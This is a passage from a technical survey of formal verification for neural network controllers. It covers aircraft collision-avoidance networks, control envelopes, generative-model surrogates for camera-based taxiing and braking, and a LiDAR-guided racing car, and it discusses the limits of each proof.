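The restriction on the intruder matters more. The table's model lets it accelerate up or down at an eighth of gravity, about 4 feet per second squared, but the proof assumes it stays level. In the example above, an intruder that accelerated upwards at this rate for 10 seconds would gain 200 feet, most of the 250 that the ownship gains. Julian and Kochenderfer explain that the probabilistic model allows a trade-off between guarding against an unlikely manoeuvre and avoiding an unnecessary alert, whereas a proof fails if the manoeuvre is possible at all. *Generating Probabilistic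 Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers* (2021) keeps the probabilities for the VerticalCAS networks, so its guarantees depend on a probabilistic model of how the aircraft move.

To model a pilot who responds late, Julian and Kochenderfer add the last three advisories to the state and let the pilot follow any of them. They find many possible collisions with this model. If the intruder is slightly higher, the policy advises a descent. A pilot still following an older advisory to climb passes above the intruder, so the policy switches to advising a climb. The pilot can then follow the older advisory to descend and pass back below the intruder.

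A pilot who always responds three seconds late is ordinary, so an encounter with that delay could occur in flight. But the model also permits a pilot who obeys the newest advisory and then goes back to an older one. A counterexample that depends on this behaviour is less credible, and replaying it with a fixed delay would reveal the dependence. Julian and Kochenderfer removed the problem by not allowing the policy to make a second reversal. The proof then covers the network together with this rule, so the aircraft must use both.

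HorizontalCAS has less room for error. The first networks kept the aircraft at least 1,046 feet apart, but allowing even slightly inexact turns led to a possible collision. The retrained networks tolerate small turns because they give alerts more often. With position errors of up to 5% of the distance to the intruder, the proof failed because many cells allowed both strong left and strong right turns, so the policy might keep reversing.

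The proof also failed when the intruder was as fast as the ownship. Julian and Kochenderfer attribute this partly to loose bounds, which let the intruder come closer than it could in reality. But they add that the method can't succeed against an intruder that manoeuvres at least as well as the ownship, because such an intruder can chase the ownship into a collision. Such a chase is physically possible, but it would be a deliberate attack. Ordinary pilots don't chase other aircraft, though this is hard to express as a constraint. A limit on turn rate, for example, excludes many chases but also some harmless turns.

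### Backward from every collision

In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) examined the 45 benchmark networks in the situation they were trained for. Their model assumes conditions that favor the system: the intruder flies straight at constant speed, the sensors are perfect, and the ownship follows each advisory immediately and exactly. But the speeds of the two aircraft can take any value in the networks' operating range, up to 1,200 feet per second.

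They round the state before passing it to the network, for example to the nearest cell of 500 feet in position, 100 feet per second in speed and 1.5 degrees in heading. All states in a cell then receive the same advice, as with Trainify's boxes, and evaluating the network once gives that advice.

The search runs backwards because collisions make up a tiny part of the possible encounters. It has four steps:

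1. Divide the collision states into small sets, one for each combination of position, heading, speeds and last advisory.
2. For one set, compute exactly where the aircraft could have been a second earlier. This is possible because, for a fixed turn rate, the motion over one second is a linear map that can be inverted.
3. Run the networks on the rounded versions of these earlier states, and keep only the states in which the policy would have given the advisory that leads to the collision.
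4. Repeat from the states that remain. If none remain, no run ends in this collision. If some lie more than 60,760 feet apart, outside the system's range, an ordinary encounter leads to it.

The first search covered about 1.27 million sets and usually found a collision within a minute. A collision of the rounded system might be spurious, so Bak and Tran replayed its starting point with the original networks and no rounding. If the replay was safe, they halved the cell sizes and searched again. Four of the collisions that survived this test were:

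| Ownship speed | Intruder speed | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 83 knots | 660 knots | The policy advises a turn as soon as the intruder is in range, but the aircraft still collide |
| 68 knots | 652 knots | The ownship turns back into the intruder's path on the policy's advice |
| 571 knots | 710 knots | The aircraft approach from different altitudes and are 498.5 feet apart when these meet |
| 66 knots | 231 knots | The advice switches from a weak left to a strong right turn seconds before the collision |

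The second case is disturbing because the policy causes the collision. If both aircraft had flown straight on at their initial speeds, they would have passed more than 4,000 feet apart. But the first two cases both need an intruder flying at nearly the sea-level speed of sound, which few aircraft can reach. In the third case, the intruder's speed is supersonic at any altitude, and the aircraft are only 1.5 feet inside the limit.

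The fourth case could easily happen. A small drone may fly at 66 knots and a propeller airliner at 231, and the airliner only has to hold its course and altitude for 159 seconds. The two start on courses that would bring them within about 75 feet of each other, which is the situation the system is meant to handle. Bak and Tran suspect the fault lies in how the network receives the intruder's direction. The angle for an intruder directly behind can be either $\pi$ or $-\pi$, and the advice switches when the input jumps from one to the other.

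The favourable assumptions make these counterexamples stronger. A real pilot *may* respond at once and a real intruder *may* fly straight, so the model leaves out some behaviour but adds hardly any. This makes it close to an under-approximation, in which any violation found could really happen. The same assumptions weaken any proof, because they exclude pilots who respond late and intruders that turn.

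Bak and Tran proved the rounded system safe for restricted speeds. The proof took 32 minutes for ownship speeds between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second (592 to 711 knots), which few drones reach. It took about a minute for the two fixed speeds from the HorizontalCAS study, 200 and 185 feet per second. Both proofs apply only if the aircraft's computer rounds its inputs in the same way. The model also checks for collisions only once per second. Two aircraft approaching head-on, each at 1,200 feet per second, would cross the 1,000-foot danger zone in less than half a second, so they could enter and leave it between checks. Bak and Tran note that standard methods for enlarging the sets could cover the time in between.

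Random simulation would probably have missed the most plausible collision. Bak and Tran simulated 150 million encounters at equal altitude, in batches of 1.5 million, and found about 17 collisions per batch. The intruder flew at 927 feet per second or faster in all of these collisions, while the airliner in the fourth case flies at 390 feet per second.

These networks are for an early prototype, so the collisions do not show that the current ACAS Xu is unsafe. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) checks vertical and horizontal networks against the lookup table at every point in it. This check can show that a network gives the table's advice at those points, but whether the advice prevents collisions still depends on the table and on how people respond.

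### Proving an envelope first

Both studies track the aircraft second by second and run the network as they do so. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, 2024) separates these two tasks with a method called VerSAILLE. The method relies on a *control envelope*, a rule that specifies which actions are safe in each state, but not which one to take. *CESAR* (2023), a method for generating such rules, gives the example of a train that may always brake but may accelerate only when the end of its permitted track is far enough away.

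The vertical example has a simple envelope. Let $h$ be the ownship's height above a level intruder and $\tau$ the number of seconds left. Every second, the policy chooses between holding altitude and climbing at 25 feet per second. As long as

$$h+25\tau\ge100,$$

the ownship can still get 100 feet above the intruder in time. The envelope always permits climbing, and it permits holding if the condition will still be true a second later, that is, if $h+25(\tau-1)\ge100$.

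Induction shows that the envelope is safe. Climbing for a second adds 25 feet to $h$ and subtracts 1 from $\tau$, so the left side of the condition stays the same. Holding is permitted only when the condition will still be true afterwards. The condition therefore remains true whatever permitted actions the controller takes, and at $\tau=0$ it becomes $h\ge100$.

To show that a particular network is safe, it is now enough to show that it never chooses a forbidden action while the condition is true. The solver looks for values of $h$ and $\tau$ with

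$$h+25\tau\ge100,\qquad h+25(\tau-1)<100,\qquad \pi(h,\tau)=\text{hold}.$$

This query contains one copy of the network and no transition relation. If it is UNSAT, every action of the network is one that the envelope permits, so the induction also holds for the network. In general, if $J(x)$ is the condition that the envelope preserves and $E(x,u)$ says that it permits action $u$ in state $x$, the query is

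$$J(x)\;\wedge\;u=\pi(x)\;\wedge\;\neg E(x,u).$$

$J$ and $E$ now encode the model of the world. In the example, 25 is the ownship's climb rate, and the intruder has no term because it is assumed to stay level. If the intruder may climb at up to 5 feet per second, the condition becomes $h+20\tau\ge100$, and holding requires $h-5+20(\tau-1)\ge100$. The query is no larger, but the envelope needs a new proof. Passing the old query does not guarantee that a network is safe against the climbing intruder.

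Teuber and colleagues write the envelope's proof in differential dynamic logic, a logic for programs that contain differential equations, and check it with the proof assistant KeYmaera X. The proof therefore covers continuous motion, including the time between decisions, and holds for any number of steps. It does not use Euler's formula, so it needs no error bound for that formula.

However, a SAT answer means only that the network can leave the envelope. An envelope may forbid harmless actions, and $J$ may include states the network would never reach. Each violation needs a simulated run to show whether a collision follows.

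### What the envelope showed about VerticalCAS networks

An aircraft that accelerates follows a parabola, so realistic envelopes contain squares and products. Teuber and colleagues handle these with the Mosaic procedure, which is unrelated to Bacci and Parker's method of the same name. Teuber's Mosaic encloses each nonlinear constraint with OVERT and splits the query into linear ones for an ordinary network verifier. When the verifier finds a violation, an exact solver checks the original constraint over the surrounding region where the network is linear. This removes the spurious counterexamples that the enclosures cause. For the hardest aircraft query, naive splitting could give 39 trillion linear cases, while Mosaic generated about 19,000.

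The envelope for the aircraft came from earlier work by Jeannin and colleagues, who had also shown that the original ACAS X proposal was unsafe in some encounters. Teuber and colleagues checked eight VerticalCAS networks, one for each previous advisory other than "clear of conflict". The intruder flew level, with 6 to 40 seconds left. The networks for "do not climb" and "do not descend" never left the envelope, and each took about 20 minutes to verify. The other six left it in 5,259 to 49,428 regions of their input space. In one case, the network changes the ownship's advisory from a climb to a descent, and a near mid-air collision follows six seconds later.

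This may not contradict Julian and Kochenderfer's proof that VerticalCAS is safe against a level intruder, because the networks differ (six layers of 45 units instead of five layers of 25) and so do the starting points. Julian and Kochenderfer begin when the countdown starts, and include only the situations that the policy's own advice can lead to. Teuber and colleagues include every situation from which the envelope could still prevent a collision, whatever the previous advisory. Some of these situations might never arise if the network had advised the pilot from the start.

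Whether the six-second collision could occur in flight therefore depends on what happened before it. If the intruder has been level and visible all along, the aircraft may never get into that situation. It could arise if the intruder climbs and then levels off, or if the sensors detect the intruder late. Teuber and colleagues also searched, though not exhaustively, for collisions with climbing or descending intruders, and found some even for the two networks that had passed.

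The two positive results cover only the decisions of those two networks. Once one of them gives a different advisory, another network takes over, and the other six can all make unsafe decisions. The check also ignores "clear of conflict", following earlier work, so a network that always gave this advice would pass, although it would never prevent a collision.

Teuber and colleagues' other case studies show the benefits of leaving the transition relation out of the query. For cruise control, they took 124 seconds to verify a retrained policy with four layers of 64 units for drives of any length, except at very small distances, where a backup controller would have to brake. They also tried four tools that follow the system step by step, using the original policy and only 0.009% of the states. Only NNV proved anything, and it took 711 seconds to prove safety for a tenth of a second of driving.

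They also trained a policy to steer an airship around obstacles in gusty wind. It completed 30,000 test steps without a crash, but verification found unsafe actions in large parts of the input space. The tests drew each gust at random and rarely produced the dangerous sequences of gusts, while the envelope used in verification allowed for every sequence.

### Later work on envelopes

The method works only if someone has proved an envelope for the system. *From Zonotopes to Proof Certificates* (2025) aims to produce envelopes automatically. It looks for a *robust control invariant set*, a set of states where some action can always keep the system within the set despite disturbances. Computing the reachable set over a short period is enough to confirm this property, and a derivation in differential dynamic logic then extends safety to unlimited time.

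*Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (2025) adapts an envelope to a network that scores braking, keeping the current speed and accelerating. The original controller, which is proved safe, always permits braking when the other car is ahead and accelerating when it is behind. Any other action requires a safe distance. The paper adds the network's three scores to this controller and proves that the original could already do everything the new version does, so the existing safety proof still applies. The new version keeps the original distance checks, and the guarantee covers a particular network only if its choices satisfy them.

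## Taxiing and emergency braking from camera images: a learned model in place of the camera

The collision avoidance policies received positions and speeds as numbers. A policy that steers by camera receives an image, and nobody can write down an equation for the images a camera may produce in a given state. For an aircraft two metres left of the centreline, the pixel values also depend on the light, the paint on the runway and the dirt on the lens. Letting the solver choose every pixel would be sound, but, as with stacked video frames, the solver would return noise that no camera could produce.

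Researchers therefore replace the camera with a perception surrogate, a neural network $g$ that generates an image from the state $x$ and a few extra numbers $z$, called latent variables. The query then contains

$$o_t=g(x_t,z_t),\qquad z_t\in Z,\qquad u_t=\pi(o_t).$$

The latent variables are nondeterministic inputs with values in the box $Z$. Because $g$ and $\pi$ are both networks, the solver can treat them as one network with a handful of numbers as input instead of thousands of pixels.

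### Generating the view of a runway

Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, built such a surrogate for a small aircraft that taxis down a runway at 5 metres per second. The state consists of the distance $p$ from the centreline and the heading error $\theta$. A network estimates both from the image of a camera on the wing, and a simple formula turns the estimates $\hat p$ and $\hat\theta$ into a steering angle,

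$$\phi=-0.74\,\hat p-0.44\,\hat\theta,$$

with $p$ in metres and the angles in degrees. The aircraft must stay within 10 metres of the centreline.

The images are only 8 by 16 grey pixels. Katz and colleagues recorded 10,000 of them in the flight simulator X-Plane, on a single 200-metre stretch of runway. They trained the surrogate as a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which one network, the generator, learns to produce images that are hard to tell from the recorded ones, while a second learns to tell them apart. The best generator used convolutional layers, which most verifiers of the time could not handle, so the team trained a plain ReLU network with four hidden layers of 256 units to copy its output.

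They also tried training the ReLU network directly against the second network, but the ReLU network then appeared to generate only views between the painted dashes of the centreline. A proof based on that generator would not have covered any image with a dash in view, and the solver would not have detected the omission.

The surrogate has two latent variables, meant to capture what changes as the aircraft moves along the runway, such as how much of a dash is visible. Katz and colleagues tracked the aircraft from cell to cell, as Julian and Kochenderfer did for collision avoidance. For each of 16,384 cells, they computed the lowest and highest steering angle over every state in the cell and every latent value. An aircraft that starts anywhere on the runway with a reasonably small heading error stays on the runway. If that error is at most 10 degrees, the aircraft is near the centreline within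 16 seconds and stays there.

Katz and colleagues state that these guarantees hold only for images the generator can produce. To measure how much that leaves out, they searched for the generated image closest to each training image $o_i$, recorded in state $s_i$:

$$\min_{z\in Z}\;\lVert o_i-g(s_i,z)\rVert.$$

The distances are useful for comparing generators, and they were larger for the generator that left out the dashes. But Katz and colleagues don't expect any distance to be exactly zero, and they don't say how small a distance must be for the proof to apply to the recorded images.

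### Joining several steps into one network

The cell method loosens the bounds in two ways. It combines the worst steering angle and the worst heading in a cell, although the two may never occur together. It also rounds the result outwards to whole cells after each step. In *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems*, Cai, Fan and Bak (2024) reduced the first error by analysing the generator, the policy and the dynamics together. They reduced the second by unrolling two or three steps into one large network and rounding only at the end.

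On the taxiing problem, joining the parts of a single step shrank the set of cells in which the aircraft finally settles from 661 with the original method to 383, and unrolling two steps shrank it to 240. But computing time rose from 51 hours for single steps to 3,955 hours for pairs. With cells twice as wide and twice as high, only the two-step version was precise enough to prove that the aircraft stays on the runway.

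Cai and colleagues then introduced a harder benchmark in which a car must stop before it hits a stationary vehicle. The state is the distance $d$ and the speed $v$, and the policy sets the brakes 20 times per second using a 32 by 32 pixel image and the true speed. They divided distances up to 60 metres and speeds up to 30 metres per second into 10,000 cells, each 0.6 metres by 0.3 metres per second.

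When they analysed one step at a time, they could not prove any cell safe, not even for a car 60 metres away and almost at rest. The slowest cells contain all speeds from 0 to 0.3 metres per second. A car at 0.3 metres per second may still be moving after one step, and if it started at the edge of its cell nearest the obstacle, it may have rolled into the next cell. The method records only which cell the car is in, so the car may again be at the edge nearest the obstacle, moving at 0.3 metres per second. In about a hundred steps, or five seconds, the car in the analysis can cross 60 metres and hit the obstacle, while a real car at that speed would cover at most 1.5 metres.

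Unrolling gives the brakes time to act before the next rounding. Unrolling two steps proved 384 cells safe, and unrolling three proved 2,669 safe. Simulated runs from 3,463 other cells ended in a collision, which left 3,868 cells undecided. Slowing the policy down reduced the undecided share from 39% to 7% at 10 decisions per second and to 3.5% at 5 decisions per second. The slower policies caused collisions from slightly more cells, but the car moved further per step, so rounding mattered less.

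### One image per state

Latent variables also loosen the bounds. A GAN's latent variables have no physical meaning, so nobody can say which range covers a given set of real conditions, and a wide range lets the generated images vary so much that the reachable sets can grow very large. *Deterministic World Models for Verification of Closed-loop Vision-based Systems* (Geng, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) removes the latent variables. Its world model, a network that learns to predict what an agent will observe, generates exactly one image for each state.

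The surrogate was trained to match the recorded pixels and also to make the policy choose the same action as it would from the recorded image. The second aim improves the surrogate's accuracy where that affects the motion, but a different policy would need a newly trained surrogate.

Their method proved 85% of the successful starting cells on a cart-pole balancing task, compared with 76% for a GAN surrogate. On a pendulum task, the figures were 93% and 76%. In both tasks a program draws the same image every time for a given state, so a model with one image per state covers every possible image. On a road, where the image also depends on the lighting, such a model would cover only one lighting condition.

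Even here the generated images differ slightly from the drawn ones. Geng and colleagues widened the reachable sets by a statistical bound on how much this difference changes the trajectories. The share of successful cells they could prove then fell from 85% to 13% for the pole and from 93% to 65% for the pendulum. The pole's bound has to be wide because small errors grow quickly when a pole is about to fall.

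A revised version of the work reports that, in four tasks, the generator and the policy together accounted for 67% to 78% of the looseness in the sets on average, and the dynamics for the rest. For the unicycle, almost all the looseness came from the dynamics. The difference suggests that better enclosures of the motion would help camera-guided systems less than the unicycle.

### Latent variables that stand for lighting

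In *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) keep latent variables but tie them to physical conditions. In their model for colour images of the braking task, the only latent variable is the altitude of the sun, from 0 to 90 degrees. A proof over that range therefore covers a set of physical conditions that an engineer can identify.

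Their network first turns the state into a stack of feature maps, which are grids of numbers that represent shapes in the scene. The latent variable enters only near the end, where it rescales and shifts each map:

$$h\;\mapsto\;(1+\gamma(z))\,h+\beta(z).$$

Here $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are linear functions of $z$ with an added constant. The sun can therefore change brightness, contrast and colour, while the position of the car ahead depends on the state.

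This design also suits verifiers, because the only unusual operation is the product of $\gamma(z)$ and $h$, and a product of two bounded quantities has simple linear bounds. If a scaling factor $s$ lies between 0.8 and 1.2 and a feature $h$ between 0 and 1, then

$$\max(0.8h,\;1.2h+s-1.2)\;\le\;sh\;\le\;\min(1.2h,\;s+0.8h-0.8),$$

and neither side is off by more than 0.1. The bounds need no logarithms, unlike OVERT's treatment of products.

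Akinwande and colleagues recorded 13,056 frames in CARLA, a driving simulator, over 240 runs, each with a different sun altitude. Training took about 30 seconds. They compared their models with the earlier generators on frames held out of their own training data. The table gives the root mean square error (the typical pixel error, on a scale from 0 to 1) and the structural similarity, which is 1 when two images have the same local patterns.

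| Benchmark | Surrogate | Parameters | Pixel error | Structural similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxiing | ReLU generator from 2021 | 232,000 | 0.041 | 0.849 |
| Taxiing | World model | 231,000 | 0.032 | 0.904 |
| Braking, grey | GAN from 2024 | 430,000 | 0.186 | 0.449 |
| Braking, grey | World model | 30,000 | 0.167 | 0.713 |
| Braking, colour | GAN from 2024 | 3,860,000 | 0.191 | 0.489 |
| Braking, colour | World model | 29,000 | 0.118 | 0.823 |

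The taxiing comparison is more convincing than the braking one, because the older generator had indirectly learned from the test frames and still did worse. The braking test frames come from the same recording sessions as the world model's training data, while the GANs were trained on images that Cai and colleagues have not published, so part of the gap may reflect a different scene or camera setting. The colour world model also received each frame's true sun altitude, while the GANs' latent variables were fixed at the middle of their range.

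### All 10,000 grey cells decided

The same paper presents a verification procedure that builds on CLIPPER. For each cell, the procedure first simulates thousands of runs and marks the cell as falsified if any run ends in a collision. Otherwise it computes forward reachable sets, tightens their bounds and splits the cell into smaller pieces. For pieces that remain undecided, it tries unrolling several steps together.

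If all this fails, the procedure also works backwards. It takes the reachable set at an intermediate step, computes an over-approximation of the states from which a collision is still possible in the remaining time, and checks whether the two sets overlap. If they don't, the cell is safe. Each computation covers only part of the run, so it accumulates less error.

| Images and surrogate | Method | Verified | Falsified | Undecided | GPU-hours |
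|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grey, GAN | Three steps unrolled (2024) | 2,669 | 3,463 | 3,868 | 374 |
| Grey, GAN | New procedure (2026) | 6,536 | 3,464 | 0 | 1,043 |
| Colour, world model | New procedure (2026) | 4,677 | 3,498 | 1,825 | 550 |

Of the 6,536 grey cells proved safe, the backward search decided 3,774 and unrolling only three. Akinwande and colleagues do not yet know why unrolling helped so little. The 374 GPU-hours are hard to compare with the other times because Akinwande and colleagues list them for the policy that acts 20 times per second, but Cai and colleagues give them in their text for the version that acts 10 times per second.

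The grey result uses the GAN that Cai and colleagues released, so its success in deciding every cell is due to the verification procedure, not the world model. The world model made the colour benchmark feasible, because the query with the colour GAN did not fit in the graphics card's memory. The procedure has not yet reached 1,822 of the 1,825 undecided colour cells. On the grey benchmark, the last fifth of the cells took 880 of the 1,043 GPU-hours. If the colour cells follow the same pattern, Akinwande and colleagues expect the full colour benchmark to take about 3,600 GPU-hours.

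The colour result also concerns a different policy from the one in the benchmark. The released policy estimates the distance with an attention network, which weighs each part of an image against every other part and is hard to bound. Akinwande and colleagues replaced this perception head with a convolutional one. In a separate test, they counted the cells that they could verify with each head in 10 GPU-hours:

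| Perception head | Parameters | Cells verified | Average distance error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | 98,000 | 120 | 0.384 m |
| Attention, small | 112,000 | 55 | 0.383 m |
| Attention, released size | 1,730,000 | 10 | 0.166 m |

The head that was easiest to verify made more than twice the error of the released head, for which there is no proof yet. An engineer who chooses the easier head to get a proof therefore gives up accuracy on the road.

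### Whether the proof covers the camera

The solver's bounds contain every image that the surrogate can generate from the states and latent values in the query, so they are sound for the surrogate, apart from rounding errors. Akinwande and colleagues compute most of their bounds in 32-bit arithmetic and do not claim to cover these errors.

A proof about the real vehicle requires a surrogate that can generate every image the real camera can produce, and no surrogate described here does so. With one latent variable, the colour images that a surrogate can generate for a given state form a curve in a space of 3,072 pixel values, and even slight sensor noise moves a real frame off that curve. The world model's squared error on a colour frame is, on average, what would result from flipping 43 of the 3,072 values from black to white. The policy may respond to a real frame as it does to the nearest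 generated one, but nobody has proved a bound on the difference between the two responses. Akinwande and colleagues state that no formal guarantee links their surrogate to the camera, and their test frames come from a simulator too.

A modeller could add a tolerance to every pixel and let the solver choose the deviation. The model would be sound if the tolerance covered every real frame, but testing can confirm this only for the frames in the test set. Thousands of free pixel deviations would also let the solver vary the image far more freely than real noise does. Katz and colleagues leave combining a generator with pixel noise to future work.

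The latent box leaves out further images. Katz and colleagues trained their generator with latent values between $-1$ and 1, but verified only the range from $-0.8$ to 0.8, because values near the edge often produced images with visible defects. This excludes 36% of the latent values. Excluding them hardly changed the distance measure, so the excluded images were probably of little use, but the decision to exclude them depended on looking at the images.

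The box for the grey braking images is much narrower. Cai and colleagues limit each of the four latent variables to $\pm0.01$, although they describe the generator as using a standard normal distribution. Under that distribution, one value falls in this range with probability 0.008, and all four do with a probability of about 4 in a billion. The solver therefore covers hardly more than one image at each distance, and the complete result of 2026 has the same limit. With a wider box, all 3,464 falsified cells would remain falsified, and some of the 6,536 verified ones could also fail.

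The colour model covers the whole range of sun altitudes but no other variation, such as rain, clouds, a dirty lens, other towns or unfamiliar vehicles, unless it changes the image in the same way as the sun does. The taxiing proofs are similarly limited to 200 metres of one runway.

In another respect, the colour model permits too much. Each training run had a fixed sun altitude, but in the query the solver can choose a new one at every step, so the sun can jump from the horizon to the zenith within a twentieth of a second. Like the free choice of the corridor robot's location, this freedom is sound but can produce spurious counterexamples.

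Suppose an aircraft at distance $x$ from the centreline overcorrects, so that $x'=x-1.5(x+e)$, where $e$ is the error that the light causes in its estimate of $x$, between $-1$ and 1 metre. If the light stays the same, an aircraft that starts on the centreline never strays more than 1.5 metres from it and settles at most 1 metre away. If the error may switch sign at every step, the aircraft can swing almost 3 metres to either side. With a safety limit of 2 metres, a solver that allows this switching would report a violation that cannot happen in constant light.

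To stop the sun from jumping between steps, the modeller can use a single latent variable for the whole run, as with the unknown slipperiness of the frozen lake. This works in a query that contains all steps, but a method that computes a new box after each step does not carry the variable's value from one step to the next. With such a method, the modeller can divide the range of sun altitudes into narrow bands and run one proof per band, so that the sun can jump only within a band.

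### Bounding the estimate instead of the image

In both benchmarks, the image affects the motion only through the estimates that a network derives from it. A modeller can therefore leave out the image and let the solver choose any estimate within a range around the true value, $\hat x=x+e$ with $|e|\le\bar e$. The model then covers real frames even if they don't resemble generated ones, as long as the network's estimates from them stay within the bound.

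In *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, Lin, Pinto and Bansal (2025) apply this to the taxiing aircraft, with the same steering formula written in radians. They ran the perception network on simulated runway images from X-Plane, recorded its errors, and set $\bar e$ to contain a chosen share of them. They then computed, for every starting state, how close the aircraft comes to the edge of the runway if the errors are always as harmful as possible. The computation works backwards in time over a grid of about a million points and takes at most two seconds, but solving on a grid is a numerical approximation.

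An aircraft that starts on the centreline stays on the runway for 20 seconds if every error is within a bound that contains up to 99.68% of the recorded errors. With a bound that contains 99.7%, the worst errors can drive the aircraft off the runway, though some other steering gains remain safe with this bound. As with noise cut off at three standard deviations, an error outside the bound becomes more likely over a run. If each frame independently had a 0.32% chance of such an error, 72% of runs with 400 frames would contain at least one, and the proof would not cover those runs.

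The bound may also change during a run. In Lin and colleagues' other case, a lunar rover saves energy by driving without headlights, and the bound on its position error grows by 10 centimetres in each direction for every second in the dark. They assumed this rate rather than measuring it. The worst-case computation shows when the rover has to switch its lights on. Lin and colleagues also simulated 10,000 runs from each grid point with random errors, but these missed many of the unsafe states because such errors rarely push in the same harmful direction for long.

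One can also start from the safety requirement and work out how large an error it tolerates. Hsieh, Mitra and colleagues do this in their 2022 work on approximate abstractions, and later work calls the result a perception contract. For the overcorrecting aircraft above, $x'=-0.5x-1.5e$. It stays within 10 metres of the centreline if

$$|e|\le\frac{10-0.5\,|x|}{1.5}$$

at every step, which permits an error of 6.7 metres at the centre but only 3.3 metres at the edge of the runway. The proof that this contract is sufficient covers every error within it and needs no images. Whether the network keeps to the contract is a separate question, and labelled images can answer it only for the situations they show.

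Păsăreanu and colleagues (2023) use probabilities instead of a fixed bound. They build their model of the taxiing network from its confusion matrix, a table of how often the network outputs each class for each true class. Suppose that for 1,000 images from the left side of the runway, the network outputs "left" for 950, "centre" for 40 and "right" for 10. The model then assigns a probability of 0.01 to the output "right" whenever the aircraft is on the left. A probabilistic model checker can use these probabilities to compute the chance that the aircraft leaves the runway.

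That result depends on the test images being typical and numerous enough. Ten errors in 1,000 independent images are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true rate from about 0.5% to 1.8%. Errors may also depend on each other, like the slips on the frozen lake. Successive frames look almost the same, so a skid mark that causes one wrong report may well cause the next. The chance of two wrong reports in a row could then be close to 1 in 100 instead of 1 in 10,000. The modeller would have to estimate it from sequences of frames rather than single images.

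Geometric camera models compute where known objects appear in the image from the camera's position, so they need no sample of images. In the simplest version, a point $X$ metres to the side and $Z$ metres ahead appears $fX/Z$ pixels from the middle of the image, where $f$ is a constant of the camera. With $f=100$, a runway marking 2 metres to the side and 20 metres ahead appears 10 pixels from the middle. The bound then depends on measurements of the camera and the scene, and a modeller can bound the division $X/Z$ above and below with linear constraints. Geng and colleagues consider such models limited to highly structured settings, such as keeping to a lane or landing an aircraft, where a few simple shapes make up the important part of the image.

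## A verified racing car on a real track

In a corridor with flat walls, a modeller can compute a distance sensor's readings from geometry, without the learned surrogate that a camera needs. In *Case Study*, Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues (2020) wrote such a model for a one-tenth-scale racing car and trained twelve policies to steer it. They tried to verify all twelve, then drove them through a real corridor of the same dimensions. Ten passed verification, but each of these hit a wall at least once in the real corridor.

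### The car, the corridor and the rays

The car's state is its position $(x,y)$, speed $v$ and heading $\theta$. The policy picks a steering angle $\delta$ between $-15$ and 15 degrees ten times per second, while the throttle stays constant. With the constants that Ivanov and colleagues measured, the equations of motion are

$$\dot x=v\cos\theta,\quad \dot y=v\sin\theta,\quad \dot v=1.633\,(2.4-v),\quad \dot\theta=\frac{v\tan\delta}{0.45}.$$

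The speed therefore settles at 2.4 metres per second, and at full steering the car follows a circle with a radius of 1.7 metres. The corridor is 1.5 metres wide and has a 90-degree right turn.

The car's only sensor is a LiDAR, which sends out laser beams and measures the distance to the first obstacle in each direction. A full scan has 1,081 beams. Each of the twelve policies receives 21 of them, 11.5 degrees apart, with a maximum range of 5 metres.

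Let $\varphi$ be a ray's direction, measured from the direction of the corridor, with positive angles to the left. If the front wall is $d$ metres ahead and the left wall is $\ell$ metres to the side, the ray measures

$$\frac{d}{\cos\varphi}\ \text{ if it hits the front wall,}\qquad \frac{\ell}{\sin\varphi}\ \text{ if it hits the left wall.}$$

Suppose the car is in the middle of the corridor, heading straight for the front wall 3 metres away. The corner where the left and front walls meet is 14 degrees to the left of the car's heading, so a ray at 11.5 degrees to the left hits the front wall after 3.06 metres, and a ray at 23 degrees hits the left wall after 1.92 metres. If the heading is uncertain by up to 3 degrees either way, the first ray may hit either wall, and the verifier has to follow both cases.

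The inner corner on the right is harder because the reading jumps there. A ray that just touches the end of the right wall is 1.68 metres long, while one that just misses it reaches the front wall and is 3.35 metres long. Readings are also sensitive to angle when a ray is almost parallel to a wall. At 10 degrees to a wall 0.75 metres away, a ray is 4.32 metres long, and turning it by one degree changes this by 0.4 to 0.5 metres.

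Sun, Khedr and Shoukry had already verified a robot with LiDAR in *Formal Verification of Neural Network Controlled Autonomous Systems* (2018), but the sensor in their model never rotates. Each angle $\varphi$ is therefore constant, so the distance to a given wall is a linear function of position. The racing car turns, which changes these angles, so its model needs their sines and cosines.

### How Verisig treats the network

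Ivanov and colleagues used Verisig because they could not express the LiDAR model in the other tools. *Verisig* (Ivanov and Weimer, 2018) turns the neural network into a hybrid system, which follows differential equations in each of several modes and can jump between modes.

The racing policies use the smooth function tanh instead of ReLU. For a unit with input $a$, let $y(s)=\tanh(as)$. Then

$$\frac{dy}{ds}=a\,(1-y^2),\qquad y(0)=0,\qquad y(1)=\tanh a.$$

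Solving this equation from $s=0$ to $s=1$ gives the unit's output. Each layer becomes a mode that lasts one unit of artificial time, during which the car's state does not change, and a jump then computes the weighted sums for the next layer. This translation of the network is exact. Flow\*, a tool for hybrid systems, can then enclose both the car's motion and the network's output with the same Taylor models.

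The number of rays limits this method more than the network does. If $m$ rays may each hit either of two walls, a verifier that treats them separately faces up to $2^m$ cases. With rays 11.5 degrees apart, an uncertainty of one degree either way rarely affects more than one ray at a corner. In a full scan the rays are a quarter of a degree apart, so the same uncertainty affects about eight, which gives up to 256 cases in a single step. Most of these cases are impossible because every ray on one side of a corner hits the same wall, but a verifier must account for the order of the rays to rule them out.

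In the experiments, the network accounted for only 5% to 20% of the verification time. The largest policy Verisig handled had 41 rays and two layers of 64 units, but its proof is incomplete because 2 of its 100 parts did not finish within 24 hours. Verisig failed on a larger policy with 41 rays and on both policies with 61 rays. Long runs are a separate difficulty. In *Compositional Learning and Verification of Neural Network Controllers*, Ivanov, Jothimurugan and colleagues address it by dividing the track into segments and verifying a policy for each.

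### Twelve policies in two corridors

Ivanov and colleagues trained six policies with DDPG, a reinforcement learning algorithm for continuous actions, and six with TD3, a more stable successor. The reward penalized sharp steering outside turns because smooth policies are easier to verify.

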